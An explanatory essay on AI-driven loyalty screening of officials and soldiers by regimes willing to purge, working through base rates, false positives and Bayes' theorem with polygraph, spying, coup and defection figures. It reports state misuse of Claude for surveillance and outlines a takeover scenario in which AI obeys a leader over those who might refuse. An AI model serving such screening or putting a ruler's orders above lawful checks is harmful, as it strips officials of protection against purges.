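# Base rates, false positives and AI loyalty screening by regimes willing to purge

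## What is loyalty screening, and why would a ruler want AI to do it?

Loyalty screening means checking the people who work for a state, from clerks to generals, to find those who might betray or disobey its ruler. Most governments do some of it. A democracy may check whether someone who wants access to secrets has large debts or undeclared foreign contacts, while a dictatorship may check whether a colonel has ever spoken well of a rival. In AI loyalty screening, an AI system goes through the available information about each official or soldier and scores how likely that person is to turn against the ruler.

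Some of the scores will be wrong. In a country with independent courts, an official who loses a post over a false suspicion can contest the decision. Officials have no such remedy under a ruler who is willing to purge. To purge is to remove many people from a state, party or army on suspicion of disloyalty, by dismissal, prison or death.

### Why rulers depend on people who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, starts from the fact that no ruler governs alone. Even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and a large workforce to keep the economy going. Because each of these groups can refuse to work, power is spread through society to some degree even where no law limits the ruler. An order to fire on a crowd passes from a general through colonels and captains to the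 soldiers holding the rifles, and it fails if enough of them refuse to pass it on or carry it out.

Officials often refuse more quietly, for example by working slowly, losing a file or talking to a journalist. Nagawa (2026) explains in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants have room to resist abuses of power because politicians cannot perfectly observe what they think or do. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives an example from Donald Trump's first term. A career civil servant's disclosure drew attention to the administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine, and impeachment proceedings followed.

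This protection for the public is a danger to the ruler, and some rulers act on it. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of two of the country's most senior generals. After that, five of the six people Xi Jinping had appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, were gone, according to Lim (2026) in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. Lim treats the purges and the Chinese military's enthusiasm for AI as responses to the same problem of how Xi can control an army whose competence he does not fully trust. On this reading, AI is meant to make up for commanders Xi has removed or does not trust.

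Forethought mainly worries that AI could end a ruler's dependence on people who might refuse orders. In its scenario, competition pushes armies and ministries to automate, a head of state presses for systems that put the leader's orders first, and the people who might have refused lose their posts. Forethought does not expect this obedience by default, since there will be pressure to build systems that follow the law, but it considers the pressure from leaders strong enough to worry about. The scenario requires AI that surpasses top human experts, along with robots that can replace soldiers.

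Screening can weaken the check on power without replacing human staff. The ruler instead tries to find and remove those who would refuse orders. This requires far less advanced technology than replacing the staff would, because the software only has to read text and compare records.

### What counts as disloyalty

Defection means acting against the ruler from inside the state, by spying, plotting, changing sides or refusing orders. A screener has to look for different things in each case. A spy has already defected by the time anyone checks, and may have left traces such as unexplained payments or files opened without a reason. Plotters, like the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, have to recruit others and talk to one another, which gives a screener communications to intercept.

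Changing sides is harder to predict. The Romanian army turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu within days in December 1989, and probably few of its officers could have said a month earlier what they would do. Refusing an order can be even more sudden, because a soldier may not realize they are unwilling to shoot until the order arrives. A test for future refusal therefore has to predict a choice the person has not yet made, unlike a test for spies, which looks for something that already exists.

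A system that searches for hostile remarks measures officials' opinions of the ruler, which may be a poor clue to defection. Many officials complain about the ruler but still obey, and a careful plotter will praise the ruler in public.

### How rulers judged loyalty before AI

The oldest method is to ask the people around a person whether he is loyal. Secret police forces have recruited informers in offices and barracks and compiled files from their reports, and East Germany's Stasi did so on an enormous scale. Informers can hear private conversations that official records don't contain, but they can also lie, out of spite or to get a colleague's job, and a state needs a great many of them.

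Rulers have also traditionally judged loyalty by family. North Korea ranks its citizens by *songbun*, a status that depends largely on what their ancestors did around the time of the state's founding. The Chinese Communist Party still considers family among other evidence. According to ChinaTechNews' *China Communist Party tightens discipline and loyalty* (2026), a party resolution published in November 2026 calls for vetting and promoting officials by their "party spirit", judged from their daily work, conduct, remarks, social contacts and family values. It also calls for overseeing officials throughout their careers and routinely scrutinising their relatives' business activities.

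One way to screen for loyalty is to ask people directly. In the United States, *Trump's Political Loyalty Tests Aren't Just Wrong, They're Illegal* (2026), an opinion piece by the retired navy captain Jon Duffy, repeats an allegation that interviewers asked career diplomats competing for senior posts whom they had voted for. *Trust is Gone* (2026), from the diplomats' union AFSA, more broadly accuses the administration of "implementing political loyalty tests". The method is weak because a candidate who knows which answer the interviewer wants can give it.

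The polygraph, or lie detector, was supposed to get round this by recording breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The US Defense Department carried out more than 43,000 polygraph tests in a single year around 2010, more than double the number a decade earlier, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2012). Most of them screened job applicants and existing employees. The usual result was "no significant response". When the machine registered a significant response, the examiner asked for an explanation. Many people then volunteered damaging facts about themselves, so part of the information the tests produced came from people's fear of the polygraph.

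Officially, a polygraph result is only one piece of evidence and does not settle a case. In practice, it often works as a filter that decides the outcome, according to a commentary in Defense One (2025). Its author knew of agencies that had halted security clearances after strong reactions to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, even though no disqualifying conduct ever came to light.

All of these methods take human labour. A polygraph examiner tests one person at a time, and the result applies only to that day. An officer recruited by a foreign service a month later may not face another test for years.

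### What AI changes

AI cuts the labour of screening. The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes state-linked surveillance operations that the company found among users of its Claude models and banned. One was a Chinese intelligence unit concerned with religious affairs, which had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. One operator there ran four lines of work at once, feeding in material in several languages and getting back files on individuals in a fixed format, with a heading for anything that could be used as leverage over the person.

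Software of this kind can also read far more than a human staff could. A commercial surveillance firm gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25 and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for every finding. An Iranian unit analyzed 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to watch. The equivalent for a loyalty screener would be to read every email and chat message an official writes at work, whereas an informer hears only a few conversations.

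Joining records also makes screening easier. The Iranian units fed a shared system in which a single file held a person's national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action". *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems, in countries ranging from the Netherlands to China, and found that centralising administrative data for policing and political punishment was one of the features that made authoritarian practices possible. Its cases concern whole populations. Nagawa makes the same point about civil servants, arguing that records that used to sit in separate systems can now be merged and searched, which lets illiberal leaders identify and punish supposedly disloyal officials at scale.

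Once the records are joined, repeating the check takes little work. One Chinese state security bureau used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents overseas and turned the procedure into a manual for its staff. The Pentagon has been moving towards constant checking of its own personnel for a more ordinary purpose, detecting insider threats. Biometric Update, a trade publication, describes a plan to combine insider-threat data, alerts from continuous vetting and personnel analytics in one automated platform.

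Most of the people targeted in Anthropic's cases were dissidents, religious figures and members of diasporas. In *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026), Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. But a government that uses AI to watch dissidents could easily use it to watch officials too. In some ways officials are easier to watch, since the government already holds its employees' messages, personnel files and travel records. The Iranian units may have been close to doing this. Anthropic found evidence that they vetted candidates for official posts, though it does not say that Claude did the vetting.

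The work also did not need the best available AI. None of the surveillance operations used Anthropic's most powerful models. In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build a system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The state ran the finished system on its own machines with other models, so the ban on the consultant's account did not stop it.

### Reported uses on government staff

Reports of states using AI on their own employees are fewer and less certain. Turkey used an algorithm to score its officers after the failed coup of 2016. Most of the newer cases do not involve a confirmed loyalty score.

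In April 2025 Trump appointees told managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was using AI to search staff communications for language hostile to Trump or Musk, according to Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*. Reuters could not confirm the monitoring. The agency denied using AI for personnel decisions with DOGE and did not directly say whether it was watching its workers. The warning may have had an effect even if no monitoring took place, since one manager reportedly told staff to be careful what they said, typed and did.

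Sternstein (2026) reported in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that the Pentagon was preparing AI tools in July 2026 to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. After questions from Defense News, the agency that vets security clearances said its polygraph project included no large language models and no analysis of voices or facial expressions. The agency did not address other models researchers had been developing to find deceptive patterns in speech and writing.

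In China, party inspectors use data models to find corrupt officials. According to a Chinese commentary translated by Cowhig (2026) in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption*, inspectors in the city of Jingmen have 43 such models, which flagged more than 3,900 suspicious entries and produced 85 leads. Corruption and disloyalty are different offences, but the party pursues both in the same discipline campaign. Cowhig observes that the effect of these tools depends on who controls the data and who decides what counts as abnormal. In 2022, an institute in Hefei announced software that it said could gauge party members' loyalty. Huang (2022), in *China Boasts of 'Mind-reading' Artificial Intelligence that Supports 'AI-tocracy'*, treated the claim as unproven and reported the public outcry it caused.

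### The vocabulary of screening

A few terms from medical testing describe how well any such system performs. Suppose a ministry has 100 officials, 10 of whom would defect within the next year in any of the ways described above. The base rate is the share of the group that really is disloyal, here 10 per cent. That figure keeps the example simple but is probably much too high for a real ministry.

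The AI system gives every official a score from 0 to 100. The ruler's security service picks a cut-off, the score above which it treats a person as a suspect. With a cut-off of 70, the results might look like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disloyal officials | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Loyal officials | 9 | 81 | 90 |

The nine loyal officials the test flags are false positives, and the two disloyal officials it passes are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of disloyal people the test flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent. Specificity is the share of loyal people it passes, here 81 out of 90, or 90 per cent. Even at these rates, nine of the 17 officials it flags are loyal, because the test screened nine times as many loyal people as disloyal ones.

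Moving the cut-off trades one error for the other, a dilemma that *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) places at the centre of automated repression. If the security service lowers it to 50, the system might catch 9 of the 10 disloyal officials and flag 27 loyal ones along with them. At 90 it might flag a single loyal official and miss 6 of the disloyal. Only a better test, one whose scores separate the two groups more cleanly, reduces both errors together. (A cut-off is a different thing from a capability threshold, the level of AI ability at which a developer or government has said that extra safeguards are needed.)

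A ruler may be willing to use a test that accuses nine loyal officials in order to catch eight disloyal ones, even if it looks too crude to an outsider. The loyal officials can be replaced with some difficulty, whereas eight plotters left in their posts might overthrow, or perhaps even kill, the ruler. Anyone reassured by the inaccuracy of loyalty tests is assuming that somebody with power objects to the mistakes. If the ruler does not mind them, it is much less clear whether the inaccuracy protects anyone.

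## Why does an accurate test flag mostly loyal people?

Suppose an army has 10,000 officers, and 100 of them would defect in the coming year, whether by spying, plotting, changing sides or refusing orders. The base rate is 1 per cent. The security service runs an AI system over all the officers' files. The system has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, so it flags 90 of the 100 disloyal officers. Its specificity is 95 per cent, so it also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 loyal ones, or 495 people.

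| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disloyal officers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Loyal officers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All officers | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged officers are disloyal, so the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really are disloyal, is about 15 per cent. It is this low because there are 99 times as many loyal officers as disloyal ones, even though the system misclassifies only 5 per cent of loyal officers, compared with 10 per cent of disloyal ones.

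Of the 9,415 officers who pass, ten are disloyal. The residual disloyalty, the share of disloyal people left after the flagged are removed, is therefore about 0.1 per cent, down from 1 per cent in the whole army. A ruler who dismissed everyone flagged would remove nine-tenths of the disloyal officers but also lose 495 loyal ones.

### The same result as a formula

Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate, the share of loyal people whom the test flags (one minus the specificity). A group of *N* people contains *b* × *N* disloyal people, and the test flags *s* × *b* × *N* of them. It also contains (1 − *b*) × *N* loyal people, of whom the test flags *f* × (1 − *b*) × *N*. Divide the disloyal people flagged by everyone flagged, and *N* cancels out:

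positive predictive value = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

For the army, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009. The denominator is 0.009 plus 0.05 × 0.99, or 0.0585. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.154, or about 15 per cent, as before.

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and it is easier to use with odds. Before the test, the odds that any given officer is disloyal are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, *s* divided by *f*, which measures how much more often the test flags a disloyal person than a loyal one. Here the ratio is 18, so the odds become 18 to 99, or 2 to 11. The flag is strong evidence, since it makes disloyalty about 15 times as likely, but disloyalty was so unlikely before the test that the officer is still probably loyal.

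Many people misjudge how likely a positive result is to be correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI advice, gives the standard medical example. If a mammogram has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, and 1 per cent of the women screened have breast cancer, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive once have the disease. Earlier research found that patients mistook sensitivity for predictive value, and even expert clinicians had trouble with these judgments. A security chief who made the same mistake would think that nine in ten of the flagged officers were traitors.

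### Ten spies among 10,000 staff

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a US National Research Council review of the science of polygraph testing, especially for screening staff, applied this arithmetic to American government employees. Its hypothetical example has 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. The base rate of disloyalty, here meaning spying or a similarly grave breach of security, is therefore 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the figure for the army. The results depend heavily on the test's cut-off.

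| Cut-off | Spies flagged | Spies passed | Loyal staff flagged | Loyal staff flagged per spy flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | about 200 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 340 | 68 |
| High | 2 | 8 | 39 | about 20 |

The last column is the false positive index, the number of loyal people flagged for each disloyal person flagged. For the army it was 5.5.

With the low cut-off, an agency would have 1,606 suspects and could not tell from the test which eight were spies. With the high cut-off, it would have 41, few enough to investigate properly, but eight spies would keep their access to secrets. The committee called this "an unacceptable choice". It advised agencies that used the polygraph at all to treat a failed test only as a reason for a fuller investigation.

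Real results would probably be worse, because the National Research Council's committee thought the polygraph could not reach an accuracy index of 0.90 in the field. The committee based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies of specific incidents, typically staged crimes in which a liar had little to lose. Screeners have to ask vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever given secrets to an unauthorised person. The council concluded that polygraph screening strict enough to catch most serious violators would wrongly implicate hundreds, perhaps thousands, of innocent employees for each violator it caught.

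### What the accuracy index measures

An accuracy index of 0.90 means that the area under the test's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is 0.90, not that the test is right 90 per cent of the time. The curve plots the share of disloyal people flagged against the share of loyal people flagged at every cut-off, from the top of the scale, where the test flags nobody, to the bottom, where it flags everybody.

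Random guessing flags the same share of loyal and disloyal people at every cut-off, so its ROC curve is a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 under it. A perfect test has an area of 1.0. The area also equals the chance that a randomly chosen disloyal person scores higher than a randomly chosen loyal person.

The National Research Council calculated that a test with an index of 0.90 would classify about 82 per cent of each group correctly if its cut-off were set to be equally accurate for both. With an index of 0.80, the figure falls to 72.5 per cent. Both figures depend on the assumption that the two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. On that assumption, the army's test has an index of about 0.98, so it is already far better than the polygraph the committee imagined.

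The index leaves out the base rate because it uses only the shares flagged within each group, which stay the same however few disloyal people there are. Pollanen (2026) shows the effect in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* for tools that American courts use to judge whether a defendant will commit violence before trial. If the index stays at 0.70, about 70 per cent of the people flagged would go on to offend if half of all defendants did, about 25 per cent if 10 per cent did, and about 10 per cent if 3 per cent did.

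### Why the base rate matters most

The false positive index can be split into two parts:

false positive index = (*f* / *s*) × ((1 − *b*) / *b*)

The first part depends on the test and its cut-off. The second depends only on the share of the group that is disloyal. It rises from 1 when half the group is disloyal to 99 when 1 per cent is, and to 999 when 0.1 per cent is.

The National Research Council calculated the false positive index for tests of different quality, with the cut-off set each time to catch 80 per cent of the disloyal. (Its figure of 208 differs slightly from the 200 above because of rounding.)

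| Base rate | Accuracy index 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 208 | 452 | 634 | 741 |
| 1% | 21 | 45 | 63 | 73 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Replacing a test barely better than guessing with one that has an index of 0.90 cuts the number of loyal people flagged for each disloyal person flagged by a factor of about 3.5. Raising the better test's cut-off until it catches only 20 per cent of the disloyal, instead of 80 per cent, cuts that ratio about tenfold. Raising the base rate of disloyalty from 0.1 to 50 per cent cuts it a thousandfold.

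This is why a test can work well in an investigation and badly in a screening programme. If police give the 0.90 test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, it flags 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones. An interrogator who has seen these results has good reason to trust the test, but would be badly wrong to expect similar results from screening a whole ministry.

The National Research Council warned against taking its exact numbers literally because they rest on a simple bell-curve model, though it expected any realistic model to give results of similar size. The claim that the base rate matters most applies to tests with an accuracy index between 0.60 and 0.90, the range the committee examined. A much better test could push *f* close to zero. If it wrongly flagged only one loyal person in 100,000, most of the people it flagged would be disloyal, even if loyal people outnumbered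 disloyal ones 999 to 1.

### How good the test would have to be

For at least half of the flagged officers to be disloyal, the test must flag no more loyal officers than disloyal ones. At a sensitivity of 90 per cent, it flags 90 of the army's 100 disloyal officers, so it can flag at most 90 of the 9,900 loyal ones. That requires a specificity of about 99.1 per cent. If the army had only 10 disloyal officers, the test would flag nine of them and could flag at most nine of the 9,990 loyal officers, which would require a specificity of about 99.9 per cent.

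The table shows what each gain in specificity would buy for an army of 10,000, with sensitivity held at 90 per cent.

| Specificity | Loyal officers flagged | Share of flagged who are disloyal, base rate 1% | Share of flagged who are disloyal, base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 500 | 15% | 2% |
| 99% | about 100 | 48% | 8% |
| 99.9% | about 10 | 90% | 47% |
| 99.99% | about 1 | 99% | 90% |

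Higher sensitivity would help much less. If the original test caught all 100 disloyal officers while still flagging 495 loyal ones, the disloyal share of those flagged would rise only from 15 to 17 per cent. But no disloyal officers would remain in post, and a frightened ruler might care more about that.

A security service could get the extra specificity by raising the cut-off, but the test would then miss more of the disloyal. On the bell-curve model, a test needs an accuracy index of about 0.995 to combine 90 per cent sensitivity with 99.1 per cent specificity, and about 0.999 to combine the same sensitivity with 99.9 per cent specificity.

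Pollanen expresses the same requirement as a likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which a test flags disloyal people divided by the rate at which it flags loyal ones. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the ratio must reach 99 for half the flags to be right and 891 for nine in ten to be right. The pretrial tools have ratios of about 2 to 6. They work mainly from criminal histories and administrative records, so a system that can read officers' messages might do better, but their ratios show how far an ordinary scoring tool falls short.

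Scores can be recalibrated so that, for example, 15 per cent of the people who score 15 turn out to be disloyal. The scores then reflect the risk more accurately, but as Pollanen proves, recalibration cannot make the test better at telling loyal and disloyal people apart, because it keeps everyone in the same order.

### How "99 per cent accurate" can mislead

Accuracy often means the share of all verdicts that are correct, which is a poor guide when disloyalty is rare. The army's test gets 9,495 of its 10,000 verdicts right, or about 95 per cent. A clerk who marked every file "loyal" without reading it would get 9,900 right, or 99 per cent. In the polygraph example, the high cut-off gives a correct result for 99.5 per cent of employees but misses eight of the ten spies.

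A stronger claim would be that the test correctly classifies 99 per cent of disloyal people and the same share of loyal people. In the army it would then flag 99 disloyal officers and 99 loyal ones, so half of those flagged would be loyal. At a base rate of 0.1 per cent, about ten in every eleven people flagged would be loyal.

The people running a test can also make it look more accurate than it is by giving no opinion on the hard cases and counting only the rest. The National Research Council found that examiners gave no opinion on zero to 50 per cent of tests, depending on the set, in nine sets of results from the Defense Department's polygraph institute.

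Another way is to change what counts as a correct accusation. Of the first 2,000 people tested in the Department of Energy's screening programme, 85 showed a "significant response". The department cleared all 85 after they admitted minor lapses. Some of the programme's representatives took this as evidence of high accuracy, because everyone flagged had something to admit. But the committee pointed out that if the aim was to find spies, all 85 were false positives unless some were hiding something worse. Officials had also repeatedly told the committee that almost everyone with a security clearance has broken some minor rule, so people who passed the test might have admitted just as much under the same questioning.

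If a regime counts any complaint about the ruler as disloyalty, and its interrogators press each suspect until they hear one, its records will show almost no false positives.

### Screening the same people again

AI makes it cheap to repeat a check, and each repeat gives the test another chance to accuse a loyal person. White and Algeri (2023), in *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, use a simple formula for this. If a test wrongly flags a share *f* of loyal people each time, and the errors in each round are independent of those in the others, then the share it flags at least once in *T* rounds is

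1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

If errors are independent between rounds, a loyal officer screened ten times at a false positive rate of 5 per cent has a 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent, chance of being flagged at least once. Nearly 4,000 of the army's 9,900 loyal officers would therefore come under suspicion at some point. More frequent checks need far lower error rates to keep that number down. A daily check that wrongly flagged one loyal officer in 1,000 would still flag about 22 per cent of them over 250 working days, again assuming independent errors.

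Mammogram records suggest that the formula can come close to reality. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) covered 903,495 American women. Annual digital mammograms gave a false alarm 8.2 per cent of the time. The paper estimated that 56.3 per cent of women screened annually for ten years would have at least one false alarm, and the formula predicts 57.5 per cent.

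Errors are not always independent, though, because some people have a lasting trait that keeps setting off the same test. *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms* found that over ten visits, women with a history of a breast lump had a 45.2 per cent chance of at least one false positive, against 17.2 per cent for women without one. An officer with relatives abroad might be flagged repeatedly for a similar reason. If every false flag came from a permanent trait, the army's test would pick out the same 5 per cent of loyal officers in every round, and ten rounds would flag no more of them than one. In a real system, the share of loyal officers flagged at least once in ten rounds would probably fall somewhere between 5 and 40 per cent. But a test that repeats its mistakes about loyal officers is also likely to keep missing the same disloyal ones, so repeating it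 would achieve little.

Even with independent errors, repeating the test quickly becomes a bad way to find the disloyal, because each successful purge lowers the base rate and so raises the share of loyal people among those flagged next. Suppose the ruler removes everyone flagged in the first round, and no new disloyalty appears. The second round then screens 9,405 loyal officers and 10 disloyal ones. It flags about 470 loyal officers and nine disloyal ones, a ratio of 52 to one, compared with 5.5 to one in the first round. By the third round the army has one disloyal officer left on average, and the test has a 90 per cent chance of catching that officer while flagging almost 450 loyal ones.

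### Adding more data

Errors can build up in a similar way within a single round when a system checks for many warning signs at once. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks 1,000 signs, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of showing, and flags anyone who shows at least 15. It would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocents, because any 15 of the 1,000 signs are enough, whereas an innocent person would almost never show 15 particular signs chosen in advance.

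More data do not automatically make a test more accurate. With 1,000 signs and a cut-off of 15, the service would flag only about two loyal officers in an army of 10,000. If it checked 2,000 signs and kept the same cut-off, it would flag about 8 per cent of loyal officers, or more than 800 people. The service could raise the cut-off, but it would risk missing more of the disloyal. A system that weighed its evidence well would not simply count signs.

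The extra errors are also most common among the people a state already watches most closely. In a worked example, Pollanen compares two groups with the same 3 per cent rate of offending and a tool that counts ten risk markers. Because one group is policed more closely, each marker appears in the records of 35 per cent of its harmless members, compared with 15 per cent in the other group. The tool catches the same share of offenders in both groups, but only 11 per cent of the people it flags in the heavily policed group are offenders, compared with 64 per cent in the lightly policed one.

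## How rare is disloyalty among officials and soldiers?

The worked example used a base rate of 1 per cent for its army only because that made the sums easy. Real rates range from about one in 100,000 for serious spying to more than half of a garrison for changing sides, so the right rate to use depends on which kind of disloyalty the ruler is trying to prevent.

### Spying

Spies are the rarest defectors. In 2003 the National Research Council counted one major spy caught among the perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history, a rate of 0.001 per cent. The council's example of ten spies among 10,000 staff assumed a rate a hundred times higher. At the FBI's rate, the test from the army example, which flags 90 per cent of disloyal people and 5 per cent of loyal ones, would flag more than 5,500 loyal people for each spy it flagged.

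A wider count gives a similar result. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for a Pentagon research centre, identified 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences, 67 of whom began in 1990 or later. The *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, counted 4,243,937 people eligible for a clearance. The 67 more recent offenders amount to about one known offender for every 63,000 eligible people.

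This rough comparison probably overstates the rate of known spying among cleared staff, because it compares 26 years of offenders with the workforce on a single day, and some of Herbig's offenders never held a clearance. The workforce figure may also be wrong. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit for Congress, found that 63 per cent of the clearance statistics it checked at seven agencies were inaccurate or incomplete. But even if the true workforce were half the official size, the rate would only double. Undiscovered spies could raise the rate more, but even if there were nine of them for every one in Herbig's count, it would be about one in 6,300.

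Taiwan, a prime target for Chinese intelligence, has a higher rate. Its authorities prosecuted 64 people for spying for China in 2024, up from 48 in 2023 and ten in 2022, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The 64 included 28 active service members. If Taiwan has about 150,000 active-duty troops, roughly one in 5,400 was prosecuted that year. The sixfold rise in two years could reflect more spying, better detection or both.

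The National Research Council thought that telling secrets to people not cleared to hear them, including "pillow talk", was probably far more common than espionage. A security service that treats these lesser breaches as treason will find many more traitors among the same staff.

### Joining a coup

Twelve days after the failed coup of July 2016, the Turkish General Staff announced that 8,651 soldiers, or 1.5 per cent of the military's personnel, had taken part. *Military says 8,651 soldiers participated in Turkey's coup attempt*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reported that they included 1,676 rank-and-file soldiers and 1,214 cadets, some of whom may not have known what their superiors were doing. Without those two groups, the count falls to 5,761, about 1 per cent of the 570,111 staff that Bianet, a Turkish news site, found in the military's records.

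This figure comes from the winning side and covers only people who acted. It leaves out officers who knew of the plot and kept quiet, and any who were waiting to see who would win. The government evidently suspected a wider group, since it dismissed 22,920 officers and cadets, according to Turkish Minute's *Turkish Government Dismissed 22,920 Military Personnel After July 15*.

The rate also depends heavily on rank. *Turkey Formally Charges 99 Generals, Admirals For Coup Attempt* (2016) reported that within days Turkey had charged about a third of its top brass. These charges don't prove guilt, especially so soon after a coup attempt. But if all 99 were guilty, about 90 per cent of the generals and admirals flagged by the test from the army example would have been plotters, compared with about 22 per cent of the people it flagged across all personnel. A ruler who fears a coup therefore gets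 much more reliable accusations by screening only the people senior enough to lead one.

### Changing sides

Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 shows how many people may defect when a rival power takes over the place where they live. Ukraine had 13,468 military personnel there on 1 March. Only 3,991 moved to mainland Ukraine, according to defence ministry figures in UNIAN's *Third of Ukraine troops choose to move to mainland after Crimea annexation*. About 64 per cent of officers and 73 per cent of other ranks did not move.

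The security service, whose work included catching traitors, did worse. UAWire's *Ukrainian Defense Ministry* reported that only 217 of the service's 1,619 staff in Crimea moved to the mainland, so 87 per cent did not.

Staying in Crimea did not necessarily mean joining Russia. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says All Ukrainian Servicemen Left Crimea* (2014) reports the Russian defence minister's claim that 8,000 Ukrainian servicemen had stayed and applied to join the Russian army. He had an obvious interest in reporting a large number. If he was right, 59 per cent of the 13,468 tried to change sides. The Moscow Times' *With Russia Controlling Crimea, Ukrainian Army Allegiances Waver* (2014) gives an earlier Ukrainian count of 18,800 personnel, which would lower the share to 43 per cent. The article also suggests that many had practical motives. Kiev had made a poor offer to rehouse their families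 on the mainland, while Vladimir Putin promised rewards to those who switched.

### Refusing to fire

Refusals to shoot at crowds are harder to count, because armies rarely record them and much reluctance never turns into refusal. Before the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, 150 active and retired Chinese commanders signed a letter saying the army should not kill protesters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Losses in Tiananmen Square*. General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Army, refused to use force. But the army as a whole obeyed the party leadership. One source in the National Security Archive's *Tiananmen at 25 Years* (2014), a collection of declassified American cables, explains that "reluctance does not mean disobedience".

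Many of the Chinese officers who opposed the shooting also opposed the students' political demands. They were loyal to the regime but unwilling to carry out one order, so a search for hostile opinions might well have missed them.

Iran's forces held together even through the mass killing of protesters in the winter of 2025–26, when tens of thousands may have died. Good Authority's *Why Iran’s conscript army didn’t side with protesters* (2026) mentions only isolated accounts of soldiers refusing to fire. It also cites research on more than 36,000 days of protest worldwide that found conscript armies as likely as volunteer ones to use violence. Regimes also choose which forces to send, and Iran relied mainly on those it had vetted and trained for loyalty. It seemed hesitant to use its regular army, so the low number of refusals is weak evidence of what that army would have done.

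### People who would defect but have not

A person is latently disloyal if they are ready to defect in some future crisis but have done nothing against the ruler yet. A soldier who would refuse to fire on a crowd can be latently disloyal for years before anyone gives the order, or for a whole career if nobody does.

Surveys suggest that disloyalty can be very common. *Algeria's Uprising* (Grewal, Kilavuz and Kubinec, 2019) reports a survey of 1,727 people who said they were serving or retired military personnel, conducted in 2019 as mass protests brought down Algeria's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika. Around 80 per cent or more of the soldiers and junior officers supported the protests. Most senior officers did too, though their support was noticeably lower. The researchers thought the lower ranks would have been unwilling to fire on the crowds to save Bouteflika.

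The share who would have refused is probably lower than these numbers. The researchers recruited people through Facebook advertisements and did not claim that the sample was representative. More than half of the military respondents had already retired. The survey also opened one day before Bouteflika resigned, so most people who said they supported his removal were endorsing something that had already happened.

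American troops gave similar answers about a hypothetical order. In a June 2025 survey of 818 active-duty personnel, only 9 per cent said they would "obey any order", according to Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025). The Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst (2025), which ran the survey, reported that 80 per cent understood their duty to disobey unlawful orders. American law requires them to disobey such orders, but a president planning to give one would see those 80 per cent as a threat. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, does not treat the answers as predictions, and in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* she calls whether troops would really disobey "a murkier question".

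Even if only a fraction of the people who give such answers would act on them, the base rate of latent disloyalty could easily be 10 or even 40 per cent. Bayes' theorem then gives a very different result. The table applies the same test to the army of 10,000 officers.

| Base rate | Disloyal officers flagged | Disloyal officers missed | Loyal officers flagged | Share of flagged who are disloyal |
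|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 450 | 67% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 300 | 350 | 89% |

Once the base rate passes about 5.3 per cent, most of the people this test flags are disloyal. Spies and, usually, coup plotters are rarer than that, so screening for them mainly catches innocent people. But people who might refuse to shoot are common enough that a ruler who screens for them would mainly catch the people he wants to remove.

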